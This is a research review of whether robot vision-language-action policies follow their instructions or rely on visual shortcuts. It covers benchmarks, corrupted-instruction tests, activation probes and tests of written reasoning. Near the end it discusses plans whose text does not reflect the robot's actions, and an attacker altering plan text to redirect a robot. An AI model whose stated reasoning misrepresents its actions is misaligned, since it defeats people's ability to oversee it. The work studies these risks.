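A robot that still picks the right fruit after someone replaces its instruction with random characters is either guessing or getting the task from somewhere else, most obviously the scene. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines visual shortcuts (or vision shortcuts) as visual features that correlate with a particular task and that a policy uses in place of the instruction.

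Every policy tested below learned by imitating demonstrations, and the world-action models among them also learned to predict video.

### How much a scene gives away

Guo and colleagues measure the opportunity for this shortcut with scene entropy, which is the uncertainty, in bits, about which task is wanted once the initial scene is known:

H(T | S) = −Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that come from scene *s*, and p(t | s) is the share of that scene's demonstrations that show task *t*. A scene with one task has an entropy of zero, and a scene with K equally common tasks has log₂ K bits. Entropy also depends on how evenly the demonstrations are split among the tasks. If half the recordings in Ana's kitchen show the cup going to the sink and half show it going to the shelf, the entropy is 1 bit. If 19 in 20 show the sink, the entropy is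 0.29 bits, and a robot that always heads for the sink will be right 95% of the time.

RoboFollow has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each. They fall into six groups, each with its own starting scene: four groups of 16 tasks, one of 7 and one of 4. Its scene entropy is therefore

(64/75) · log₂ 16 + (7/75) · log₂ 7 + (4/75) · log₂ 4 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits,

which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 14 equally likely tasks.

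The same calculation gives LIBERO an average of 0.880 bits, equivalent to slightly under two equally common tasks per scene, but nearly all of this comes from one of its four task suites. The averages are 0 bits for Spatial, 0 for Object, 3.322 for Goal and 0.200 for Long. According to *LIBERO* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, the ten Goal tasks share the same objects in fixed spatial relationships and differ only in the goal. Ten equally common tasks in one scene give log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits, which adds 0.83 bits to the average across the four suites. The 0.200 bits for Long is what we would get if two of its ten tasks shared a scene and the other eight each had their own.

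Scene entropy counts only the tasks in the recordings, and the robot may be able to carry out many more. In LIBERO-Object, the robot could put any of several groceries in the basket, but the demonstrations in each scene show it doing so with only one of them, so the entropy is zero.

For imitation learning, low entropy has a precise consequence. Write *v* for the image, ℓ for the instruction and *a* for the action. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that

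I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is how much the instruction reduces our uncertainty about the action once we have seen the image. It can't be larger than our uncertainty about the instruction given the image. *APT* (2026) uses the same inequality to show that if this uncertainty is at most ε, the best image-only policy has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that also reads the instruction. When every scene has only one task, ε is close to zero, so reading the instruction barely lowers the imitation loss.

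*APT* adds that training will tend towards the image-only solution because it is simpler. That is plausible, but the inequality doesn't prove it. The network may still learn to depend partly on the words, so researchers have to test what it learned.

### Taking the instruction away

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with nonsense such as "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the policies moved the arm along almost the same path as before. When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing usually stood, the policies grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty space.

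These examples come from one task and don't measure success rates. There is also no correct response to "xxx", so a robot that carries on with its usual task isn't disobeying an instruction. A more serious problem is that LIBERO's test tasks, as Zhou and colleagues note, have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as its training tasks, with only tiny changes to the starting positions. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating what it learned for each scene. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further or altered the task, success rates fell sharply. With the objects moved in the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, and π0 and OpenVLA, an older VLA, never succeeded.

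Lian and colleagues trained models on images alone, without instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the image-only model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. On LIBERO, the image-only model reached 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, all within eight points of the model with instructions. On Goal, the model with instructions reached 97.4%, but the image-only model reached 9.8%, about what a policy would score by always carrying out the same one of Goal's ten tasks.

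A third pilot used BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings with more varied scenes. The image-only model reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with language. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, so language evidently carried some information about the actions in these recordings. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, the image-only model's success rate was close to zero, while their baseline with language reached 55.2%.

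In the pilots, an image-only model did well on several benchmarks. That model never had instructions, so its results don't show that a normally trained model ignores them. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested normally trained policies by leaving the instruction blank. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% without an instruction and 98.4% with one. On the Goal suite, none of the three exceeded 10.2% without an instruction.

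π0's big drop doesn't mean that it had understood its instructions, since a blank prompt can disrupt a policy just as a random string can.

### Asking for something else

A fairer test is to give the agent a counterfactual instruction, which asks for a new task in a familiar scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* introduced LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 such tasks in existing LIBERO scenes. The new instructions name objects that had only been part of the background, other groceries, new targets in longer tasks, or objects absent from fine-tuning. The benchmark measures how often the policy follows the new instruction and how often it does the scene's original task instead.

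On average, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and completed the requested task in 13.2%. It completed the original, unrequested task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the original one in 78.6%.

To check whether the policies were able to do the new tasks, the researchers repeated the 15 tasks that target background objects, after removing the object used in the scene's training task. With the same instructions, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the average over three policies rose from 20% to 40%. A less cluttered table may account for some of the improvement, but many of the earlier failures must have occurred because the familiar object drew the arm away from the requested one.

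Jiang and colleagues changed only the object named in the instruction. For example, they replaced "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", so the kind of movement and the destination stayed the same. They counted an attempt as directed at an object if the arm made a committed approach to it or tried to handle it. All figures are percentages of trials.

| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
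|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| LIBERO-Object | Fast-WAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The policies usually handled the original object well, so clumsiness can't explain these results. The two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, did no better than the VLAs, so learning to predict video didn't help. The real-robot tests cover only six scenes, but their results closely match those from simulation.

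### Why a random sentence ruins one suite and not another

Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the instructions in two ways. In the "random noun" condition, they replaced the object words with unrelated nouns such as "volcano" or "trophy". In the "random sentence" condition, they replaced the whole instruction with something like "The rusty lamp is resting next to the whale." They still measured success on the original task, so a high score means that the policy performed that task despite the corrupted instruction.

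Each cell gives three success rates, with the original instruction, with random nouns and with a random sentence. RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and its randomised version varies conditions such as lighting, clutter and camera position.

| Tasks | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
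| LIBERO-Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
| RoboTwin, clean | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |
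| RoboTwin, randomised | 71.3 / 56.1 / 47.0 | 67.4 / 48.9 / 42.1 | 91.8 / 76.6 / 38.8 | 91.6 / 76.4 / 48.6 |

When a random sentence replaces the instruction, π0.5's success rate falls from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal, but only from 92.4% to 78.6% on Long. Most of this difference comes from how well the starting scene identifies the task. All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so a policy with no usable instruction will choose the right task about a tenth of the time. If it then performs as well as usual, its success rate should be about 0.1 × 98.0 = 9.8%. On Long, if eight tasks have a scene to themselves and two share one, a policy can choose the right task from the scene alone nine times in ten. That predicts a success rate of about 0.9 × 92.4 = 83%, not far above the measured 78.6%.

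π0.5 loses about a third of its success on both Spatial and Object, and Fast-WAM falls to 37.4% on Spatial. The same reasoning would predict no loss on either, because the scene always identifies the task. So these policies react to the words even where the words are redundant, and a drop in success after scrambling the instruction is poor evidence that the policy was following it. On Object, a random sentence lowered π0.5's success by more than 30 points, but a clear request for a different object redirected it in only 13% of trials.

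In the random-noun test on Goal, π0.5 still succeeded 81.5% of the time, although the object words seem to distinguish Goal's tasks. The researchers replaced only words from a list of 45, which doesn't include "stove", so any instruction that mentioned the stove kept that word. The verbs and prepositions also stayed. Since Goal has just ten instructions, the remaining words may often have been enough to tell them apart.

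### Training scenes with sixteen tasks

If each training scene allows many tasks, a policy should be unable to do well without using the instruction. Guo and colleagues designed RoboFollow on this principle, then tested whether policies trained on it understand the words or only recognise the sentences. Its four families of simulated scenes cover spatial relations such as "to the left of" (Scene 1), object properties such as colour and size (Scene 2), routes and final orientations (Scene 3), and simple logic, including "not", "first … then" and "if … otherwise" (Scene 4). In Scene 1, the robot has to choose among similar-looking blocks that it can tell apart only by their positions relative to other objects.

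The researchers fine-tuned nine policies on all 3,750 demonstrations and tested them at four levels:

- L0 repeats a training scene and its instruction, such as picking up the block to the right of the red ball.
- L1 keeps that instruction but swaps the red ball with the green one, so it now refers to a different block.
- L2 goes back to the training scene and combines familiar words in a new way, as in "the block to the left of the red cylinder".
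- L3 changes both the scene and the instruction.

The training data includes every movement the tests require, so failures at L1 to L3 can't be due to unfamiliar movements.

The benchmark divides each task into up to three stages and scores intent (going for the right thing) separately from execution (completing the stage). A fifth of the credit depends on stopping once the task is done.

The table gives intent scores for Scene 1, followed by averages over all four scenes and all four levels. Motus and Fast-WAM are world-action models, and the rest are VLAs.

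| Policy | Scene 1, L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Average intent | Average execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0 | 8.7 | 60.9 | 48.0 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 | 48.4 | 44.9 |
| Fast-WAM | 83.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| Motus | 73.4 | 11.3 | 26.9 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 30.8 |
| Lingbot-VLA | 80.9 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 46.4 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
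| X-VLA | 76.7 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 30.9 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 32.7 | 25.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| π0.5, blank instruction | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 | 12.3 | 8.9 |

π0.5 clearly uses language here. When the researchers left its instruction blank, its intent score on Scene 1 at L0 fell from 99.1% to 16.0%. Its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 6.3%, or one in sixteen, which is what a policy would get by carrying out the same one of the sixteen tasks every time.

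At L1, though, six of the nine policies scored exactly zero on Scene 1, which is worse than picking blocks at random. Most likely, they kept going to the spot that each sentence had indicated in training. π0 is the clearest example, since it scored 98.2% at L0 and 0.0% after the objects had moved. It seems to have learned "the block to the right of the red ball" as the name of a place on the table.

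π0.5 did better than that, with 45.5% at L1 and 58.0% at L2, so it had learned something about what the words refer to. Averaged over the four scenes, its intent score fell from 92% at L0 to 56% at L1, 39% at L2 and 36% at L3. Object properties were easier to carry over to a new layout than spatial relations. In Scene 2, both π0.5 and π0 kept 77.5% intent at L1, but they fell to 32.4% and 36.3% when the words came in new combinations.

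For most policies, the average execution score is only a few points below the intent score, so wrong choices lowered their scores far more than poor execution did. OpenVLA-OFT, however, did badly even at L0, so its scores at the other levels mostly reflect how little it had learned of the tasks.

High scene entropy therefore made the policies need the instruction, but it didn't make them learn what the words mean. A policy can learn sixteen sentences paired with sixteen movements as a lookup table, and it will reproduce the demonstrations as well as a policy that has learned what "left" means. The agents that could take "red" to mean "ball" had the same problem, since nothing in their training distinguished the two rules. Demonstrating each task more often doesn't distinguish a lookup table from the correct rule either. In a version of the experiment that used only Scene 2, π0.5's intent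 score was still about 55 points lower at L2 than at L0 after the number of demonstrations per task was doubled.

Guo and colleagues also ran a small pilot on a real robot, in which π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones. Some of the gap may come from task difficulty, because the two sets of instructions covered different tasks and the policy succeeded in only one of five attempts at "pick up the blue cylinder", an instruction it had trained on.

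### Ignoring words, using them as labels, combining them

An agent can fail to follow language in more than one way, and most tests detect only some of them. In idealised form, these are the results to expect:

| What the policy does with the sentence | Instruction removed | Another trained task requested in the same scene | Same instruction, objects moved | Familiar words in a new combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
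| Ignores it | no effect | does the usual task | goes to the usual place | does the usual task |
| Uses it as a label for a trained task | has to guess | switches task | goes to the old place | has no matching label |
| Combines the meanings of its words | has to guess | switches task | finds the object | does the new task |

Removing the instruction can reveal that a policy ignores language, but not whether a policy that uses the instruction understands it or treats it as a label. A counterfactual instruction can't reveal this either if the policy has already learned that sentence in that scene. Distinguishing understanding from labeling requires moving the objects or recombining the words, as L1 and L2 do.

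Real policies fall between these types, and the same architecture can behave differently after different training. OpenVLA-OFT comes close to ignoring language on LIBERO-Object. π0 treats the sentences in RoboFollow's Scene 1 as labels. π0.5 depends on the instruction in that scene, where it trained on sixteen tasks. But it mostly sticks to the original object in LIBERO-Object, where it trained on one task per scene.

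An object's name can also send the arm to a position learned in a different scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the instruction named a different object but the scene stayed the same, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where that scene's usual target stood. The researchers call this a scene shortcut. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene, even though it was now somewhere else. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the words affect where the arm goes but send it to a remembered position.

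Zhang and colleagues also swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the policies went almost exclusively to the old position. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, although internal measurements suggest that it often registers the new position even when the arm goes to the old one.

This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 went for the scene's original object in 86.5% of trials, but the two results could be partly compatible. If the ketchup now stands where the milk stood in the milk's training scene, a policy told to pick up the milk may return to that place and pick up the ketchup. A tester who records only which object it went for will conclude that the policy followed the scene rather than the instruction. Zhang and colleagues compared only five pairs of scene and request, and the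 two groups may also have used different versions of π0.5. The low rate of instruction-following is well supported, but the reason for it in π0.5's case is less certain.

### How much comes from narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually fine-tuned these policies on a small set of tasks before testing them, and this fine-tuning may create the shortcut. Even if a policy has seen varied instructions in pretraining, fine-tuning it on one task per scene teaches it to infer the task from the scene.

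*When Vision Overrides Language* reproduced this deliberately on a real robot arm. In most of its scenes, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two alternatives. With three identical cups on the table, the robot touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when the instruction named the left cup and 30% when it named the right. The researchers chose the imbalance to resemble common practice, so the result shows what such data can do to a policy, but not how often a policy with more balanced training would fail.

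Another scene included a cube and a basketball, neither of which had appeared in fine-tuning. π0.5 succeeded with the cube in 50% of trials and with the basketball in 60%, so its earlier training had given it some ability to act on words that fine-tuning didn't cover. In four of its five failures with the cube, it did the familiar task instead.

Broader training might therefore reduce the problem. Guo and colleagues mention that the developers of π0.7, a successor to π0.5, report better instruction following with more diverse data, though not on RoboFollow. GPT-6 Astra, which was not fine-tuned on RoboDojo's tasks, sorted objects by description far more often than the specialised policies did. But the BridgeDataV2 and Fractal pilot suggests that images predict much of the behaviour even in large, varied datasets.

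A direct check would be to give one policy the same counterfactual instructions before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the policy hasn't adapted to the particular robot and camera and may be too clumsy for its choices to be clear, so the comparison would need to score which object it moves toward as well as whether it succeeds.

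## Does the agent's internal representation of the instruction govern what it does?

If a robot reaches for the ketchup when its instruction names the milk, its network may have lost the word "milk", or it may have kept the word and the robot reached for the ketchup anyway. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these failures, so researchers look for a representation of the goal in the network's activations. With some agents, they can also read text that the agent writes before it acts.

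All the VLAs in the studies of activations learned their movements by imitating demonstrations.

### What a probe can find

To train a linear probe, an investigator runs the policy on many inputs and saves a vector of activations, *h*, from each run. The probe learns a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c for every possible answer *c*, and predicts the answer with the highest score:

ĉ = argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c)

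The policy doesn't change. If the probe is accurate on examples it wasn't trained on, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the answer.

Jiang and colleagues paired each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six instructions, each naming a different object in the scene. They averaged the network's activations over the instruction's token positions, then trained probes to recover the named object from these averages. Accuracy was essentially perfect for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning.

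This result shows that the activations still contain the word "milk", but it doesn't show that the network connected the word to the carton on the table. The word enters the network at exactly these positions, so the probe would succeed even if the network only copied it forward. A second probe on the same activations is more informative, because it identified the scene almost perfectly. The same objects recur across the scenes, so the sentence alone doesn't reveal which scene it is. The network must have mixed information from the image into the positions of the words.

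A made-up policy shows how a network can hold a word, respond to it and still disobey it. Suppose its activations are just two numbers. In a scene where the training task was always the ketchup, h₁ is −1. The other number, h₂, is +1 when the instruction names the milk and −1 when it names the ketchup. The arm moves according to

a = 0.95·h₁ + 0.05·h₂,

and a negative value takes it to the ketchup. A probe can read h₂ perfectly. But changing the instruction from ketchup to milk only moves *a* from −1.0 to −0.9, so the arm still goes to the ketchup.

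In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that linear probes on the late layers of five VLAs could tell with over 99% accuracy which category of prompt the policy had received. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% when they asked for the task.

### Following the words towards the motors

Jiang and colleagues also measured how far the instruction reaches into the computation of a movement. π0.5 refines noise into actions over ten steps, and in each step the signal passes through 18 layers. Normally only the last layer's output affects the action directly. The researchers' "layerwise action lens" applies the network's own final readout to the earlier layers as well, which gives a rough idea of the action taking shape there. For a changed instruction *q*, they compare this action with the one under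 the original instruction, at the same layer *l* and step *s*:

D_q^(s,l) = (1/d) · ‖â_q^(s,l) − â_orig^(s,l)‖²

Here *d* is the number of values in the action. The images, the robot's state and the starting noise stay the same, so any difference comes from the words.

In all four policies, which include both VLAs and world-action models, a random sentence generally changed the actions most, naming a different object in the scene changed them less, and naming something absent from the scene changed them least. So the words affect the actions, but D measures only the size of a change, not its direction. In the made-up policy, switching from ketchup to milk gives a D of 0.01, and an edit that pushed the arm equally far the other way would give the same value. The lens results also come from only one successful episode per policy.

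Another analysis estimated how much the instruction contributes compared with the other inputs. Through attention, each action position *i* takes in a vector from every source position *j*. Jiang and colleagues added up these vectors over all layers to get e_ij, then calculated each source's share from their lengths:

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_j′ ‖e_ij′‖

For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, about 12% on RoboTwin and 13.5% on the real robot. The rest came from the images and the robot's state.

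The instruction can have a substantial influence even when its share is small. On RoboTwin, where its share was 1.7%, replacing it with a random sentence still cut π0.5's success by about a third. One possible explanation is that the instruction affects the actions through a route that this measure attributes to something else.

### Cutting the connections

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) tested the possible routes by blocking attention between parts of the network while the policy controlled a simulated robot. In π0.5, the words and images can exchange information inside the backbone before the action expert reads the result. The table shows π0.5's success rate, in percent, across 200 episodes per suite.

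| Blocked connection | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| Between words and image | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| From text to actions | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 39.0 |
| From image to actions | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Between words and image, and from text to actions | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 |

On Goal, the policy needs the instruction to choose among ten tasks. Hiding the text from the action expert made no difference, but keeping the words and the image apart cut success to 11.5%, about what a policy would get by always doing the same task. The instruction therefore had a large effect, and it had that effect by changing how the backbone represented the image. The attention shares count everything that arrives from the image positions as vision, so they probably understate the role of language in π0.5.

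The results for Long show why we shouldn't conclude too much from blocking one connection. With both language routes blocked, the instruction has no obvious way to reach the actions, but π0.5 still succeeded 71.5% of the time. That is close to its 78.6% success rate with a random sentence, and in most Long scenes the task can be inferred from the scene alone. Blocking only one of the two routes reduced success much more, which is hard to explain if the policy lost only information. Some of these failures probably occurred because the blocking put the network in a state unlike any in its training. Shi and colleagues caution that such tests show only what a policy needs under one particular intervention.

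OpenVLA depends on its text more directly. Hiding the text from its actions reduced success to zero in every suite. However, the hidden text included the fixed question that OpenVLA's prompt wraps around each instruction, so this result doesn't prove that the policy relied on the instruction itself.

Attention maps are weaker evidence than experiments that block attention. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the word for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 grasped that bottle under both instructions. The attention may have caused the mistake or just accompanied it. Shi and colleagues saw attention shift from the stove to the moka pot as a policy worked through a task that involved both. This doesn't show that the policy was following the instruction, because the scene alone would have suggested the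 same two objects.

### What fine-tuning does to the representation

Jiang and colleagues used UMAP, a method that places similar vectors near each other on a flat map, to plot π0.5's activations for the 60 pairs of scene and instruction. Before fine-tuning, the points clustered by the object named in the instruction. Afterwards, points from the middle layers clustered by scene, although a probe can still identify the named object from those activations. Points from the final layers were more scattered, with some grouping by object.

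The researchers then quantified the shift. They broke down the activations from before and after fine-tuning into the same 12 components and tried to predict each component's strength from the scene, the named object (the target) or both. If R²_S, R²_T and R²_ST are the shares of variation that these three predictions explain, then

- U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T is what the scene adds once the object is known;
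- U_target = R²_ST − R²_S is what the object adds once the scene is known.

If the object alone explains 70% of a component's variation and the object and scene together explain 80%, U_scene is 10%. From the second layer on, fine-tuning raised U_scene and lowered U_target for all 12 components in every layer analysed. GR00T N1.7 shifted in the same direction. Using a different method, Shi and colleagues found that robot training had reorganised π0.5's representations of text much more than its representations of images.

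We would expect this if narrow fine-tuning creates the vision shortcut. But Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the regrouping causes the wrong choices. Showing that would require reversing the regrouping and checking whether the robot then goes for the right object.

### Transplanting activations

A more direct way to test for causes is to copy activations from one run into another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, took 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's Long suite and corrupted the instructions in five ways:

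- replacing words with synonyms;
- using vaguer words, such as "kitchen appliance" for "stove";
- swapping directions, such as left and right;
- naming objects that were not in the scene;
- leaving the instruction blank.

They then restored the original activations in one layer of the action expert at a time, and measured how this changed the prediction error against the recorded demonstration:

effect(l) = error with layer *l* restored − error without restoring it

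A large effect means that the layer carries information from the instruction that influences the predicted action. The exact test requires a separate run for every layer, so the researchers also used a faster gradient-based approximation called attribution patching. It agreed closely with the exact test for GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (r = 0.09), so the effect of each layer in π0.5 remains uncertain.

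Both policies responded weakly to rewording and to the names of absent objects, and strongly to blank instructions and swapped directions. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. If a policy searched the image for each named object, changing "mug" to "trombone" should have a very different effect from changing it to "cup". The action lens gave a similar result, with absent objects changing the actions least. Swapped directions may have more effect because they often still refer to something in the scene, such as the other plate.

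No robot moved in this study, and error was always measured against the original demonstration. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore show that words influence the predicted actions, but not that the policies interpret the words correctly.

When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction, its success on Goal dropped from 90% to 6%. Success rose to 80% when they copied in the backbone's activations from runs with the real instruction. A narrower edit, made only at the positions of the instruction, restored the choice of goal in four of the five VLAs, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate action expert.

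These transplants are the best evidence that a represented goal can control behaviour. But the clearest results come from LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needed the instruction during training. On LIBERO-Object, where it didn't, π0.5 encoded the requested object but still mostly reached for the old one. A represented goal therefore seems to control behaviour only when training makes the policy depend on that goal.

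Activations closer to the motor output encode a movement more than a goal. Grant and colleagues recorded activations from late layers of π0.5's action expert during one task and injected them while the policy faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. The rate was only 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. In 50 trials on a real arm, the researchers also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording, and the gripper went to the old position every time.

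The paper concludes that the policy's movements are bound to fixed coordinates. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the injection replaced layers near the end of the action expert, which is close to replacing the actions themselves. Without the injection, the same robot went to the object's new position.

### Goals written out as text

Activations are hard to read, but some agents also write out what they intend to do. In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain-of-thought, which trains a VLA to write out its reasoning step by step and then use that text as part of the input for choosing actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zawalski's team rewrote the text once per attempt using a person's feedback, success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The gain partly reflects the person's knowledge, so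 it doesn't measure how much the policy's own reasoning helps.

SIMA 2, which learned from human play and then from reward, can also reason in text. In one demonstration, a user asked it to go to the house that was the colour of a ripe tomato. It wrote that ripe tomatoes are red, so it should go to the red house, and then went there. The written step turns an unusual description into an instruction like those in its training. But the same network wrote the reasoning and chose the key presses, and it might have found the house without writing anything. A simple test would be to change "red" to "blue" in the written reasoning and see whether the agent still goes to the red house. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, also writes out reasoning before it moves a robot, and the same question applies to it.

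*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy reached its decision. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, training a network to write "the mug is left of the plate" might help it track positions, even if its actions never depend on that sentence.

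One test of faithfulness is to interrupt the reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes a policy act after only the first *i* steps of its reasoning, and measures how far this action, A_i, is from the action A that follows the full reasoning:

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

A large distance suggests that the later steps mattered, but it is harder to interpret than a small one, because a half-finished chain of reasoning may confuse a policy. The distance was small when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, so the policy would have acted much the same without any. *Fast ECoT* attributes this to the policy's starting point, OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

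### Editing the plan

Trinh and colleagues changed the content of the reasoning instead of cutting it short. They used DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new reasoning passage before each set of ten actions, naming the objects in the scene and the next motion. A program replaced object names in the instruction or the reasoning, for instance changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". The table gives success rates for the original LIBERO-Goal tasks, measured across 600 episodes per row.

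| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | the policy's own | 97.3% |
| correct | wrong object names | 76.5% |
| wrong object names | the policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| wrong object names | correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, inserting the correct reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%. No other input named the original task, so the actions must have depended on the inserted reasoning. Success rose on all ten tasks, and the researchers had preregistered this comparison. They had predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it was 38 points lower. Evidently, either the wrong instruction or its conflict with the inserted reasoning still had some effect. The method of insertion may also have reduced success.

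The 76.5% matters to anyone who wants to predict a robot's behaviour by reading its plan. The reasoning in these episodes named the wrong objects throughout, but the robot usually did what the instruction asked, so a person who read only the reasoning would usually have expected the wrong action. The comparison somewhat favours the instruction, because most of the substitute names referred to objects that weren't on the table. A plan that named another visible object might have misdirected the arm more often. When Trinh and colleagues watched five of the episodes, the robot failed in two, and both times it went for the object named in the altered reasoning.

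Corrupting the reasoning lowered performance most where the scene didn't determine the task. In an earlier run across all four suites, scores fell by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. The vision shortcut can apparently bypass a policy's own written plan as well as the user's instruction.

Policies differ in how much the reasoning text and the instruction each affect what they do. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the two described different tasks. The robot did the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the one in the instruction.

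### What a written plan adds to coherence

A written plan makes a failure easier to locate. Suppose Ana asks for the cup by the sink and the robot brings the plate. If its plan mentions the plate, the error occurred before the arm moved, and she may be able to correct the text. If the plan mentions the cup, the error occurred in turning the text into movement.

We can then apply the coherence tests to each link. Two phrasings of Ana's request should produce the same plan, and changing "cup" to "plate" in the plan should send the arm to the plate. The robot has to pass both tests. If it writes the right plan 90% of the time and follows its plan 80% of the time, it would do both 72% of the time, if the two were independent. A robot may also do the right thing despite a wrong plan, as DeepThinkVLA often did. That helps Ana in the moment, but it makes the plan a worse guide to what the robot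 will do next.

Making actions depend more strongly on the plan also creates a risk. Trinh and colleagues point out that this dependence lets a person repair the robot's behaviour, but also lets an attacker with access to the text corrupt it. An accidental error in the plan would have the same effect. With a policy like GraspVLA, one wrong noun in the plan could override a clear instruction.

Better reasoning may reduce such mistakes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* reports that, on a synthetic test set, rewarding a policy for reasoning that matched the scene and stayed consistent from step to step made it 1.6 times as responsive to rare counterfactual scenarios as a leading policy. The reward is based on the text, however, so a policy could write an accurate, consistent plan without following it.

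## What makes the instruction count for more?

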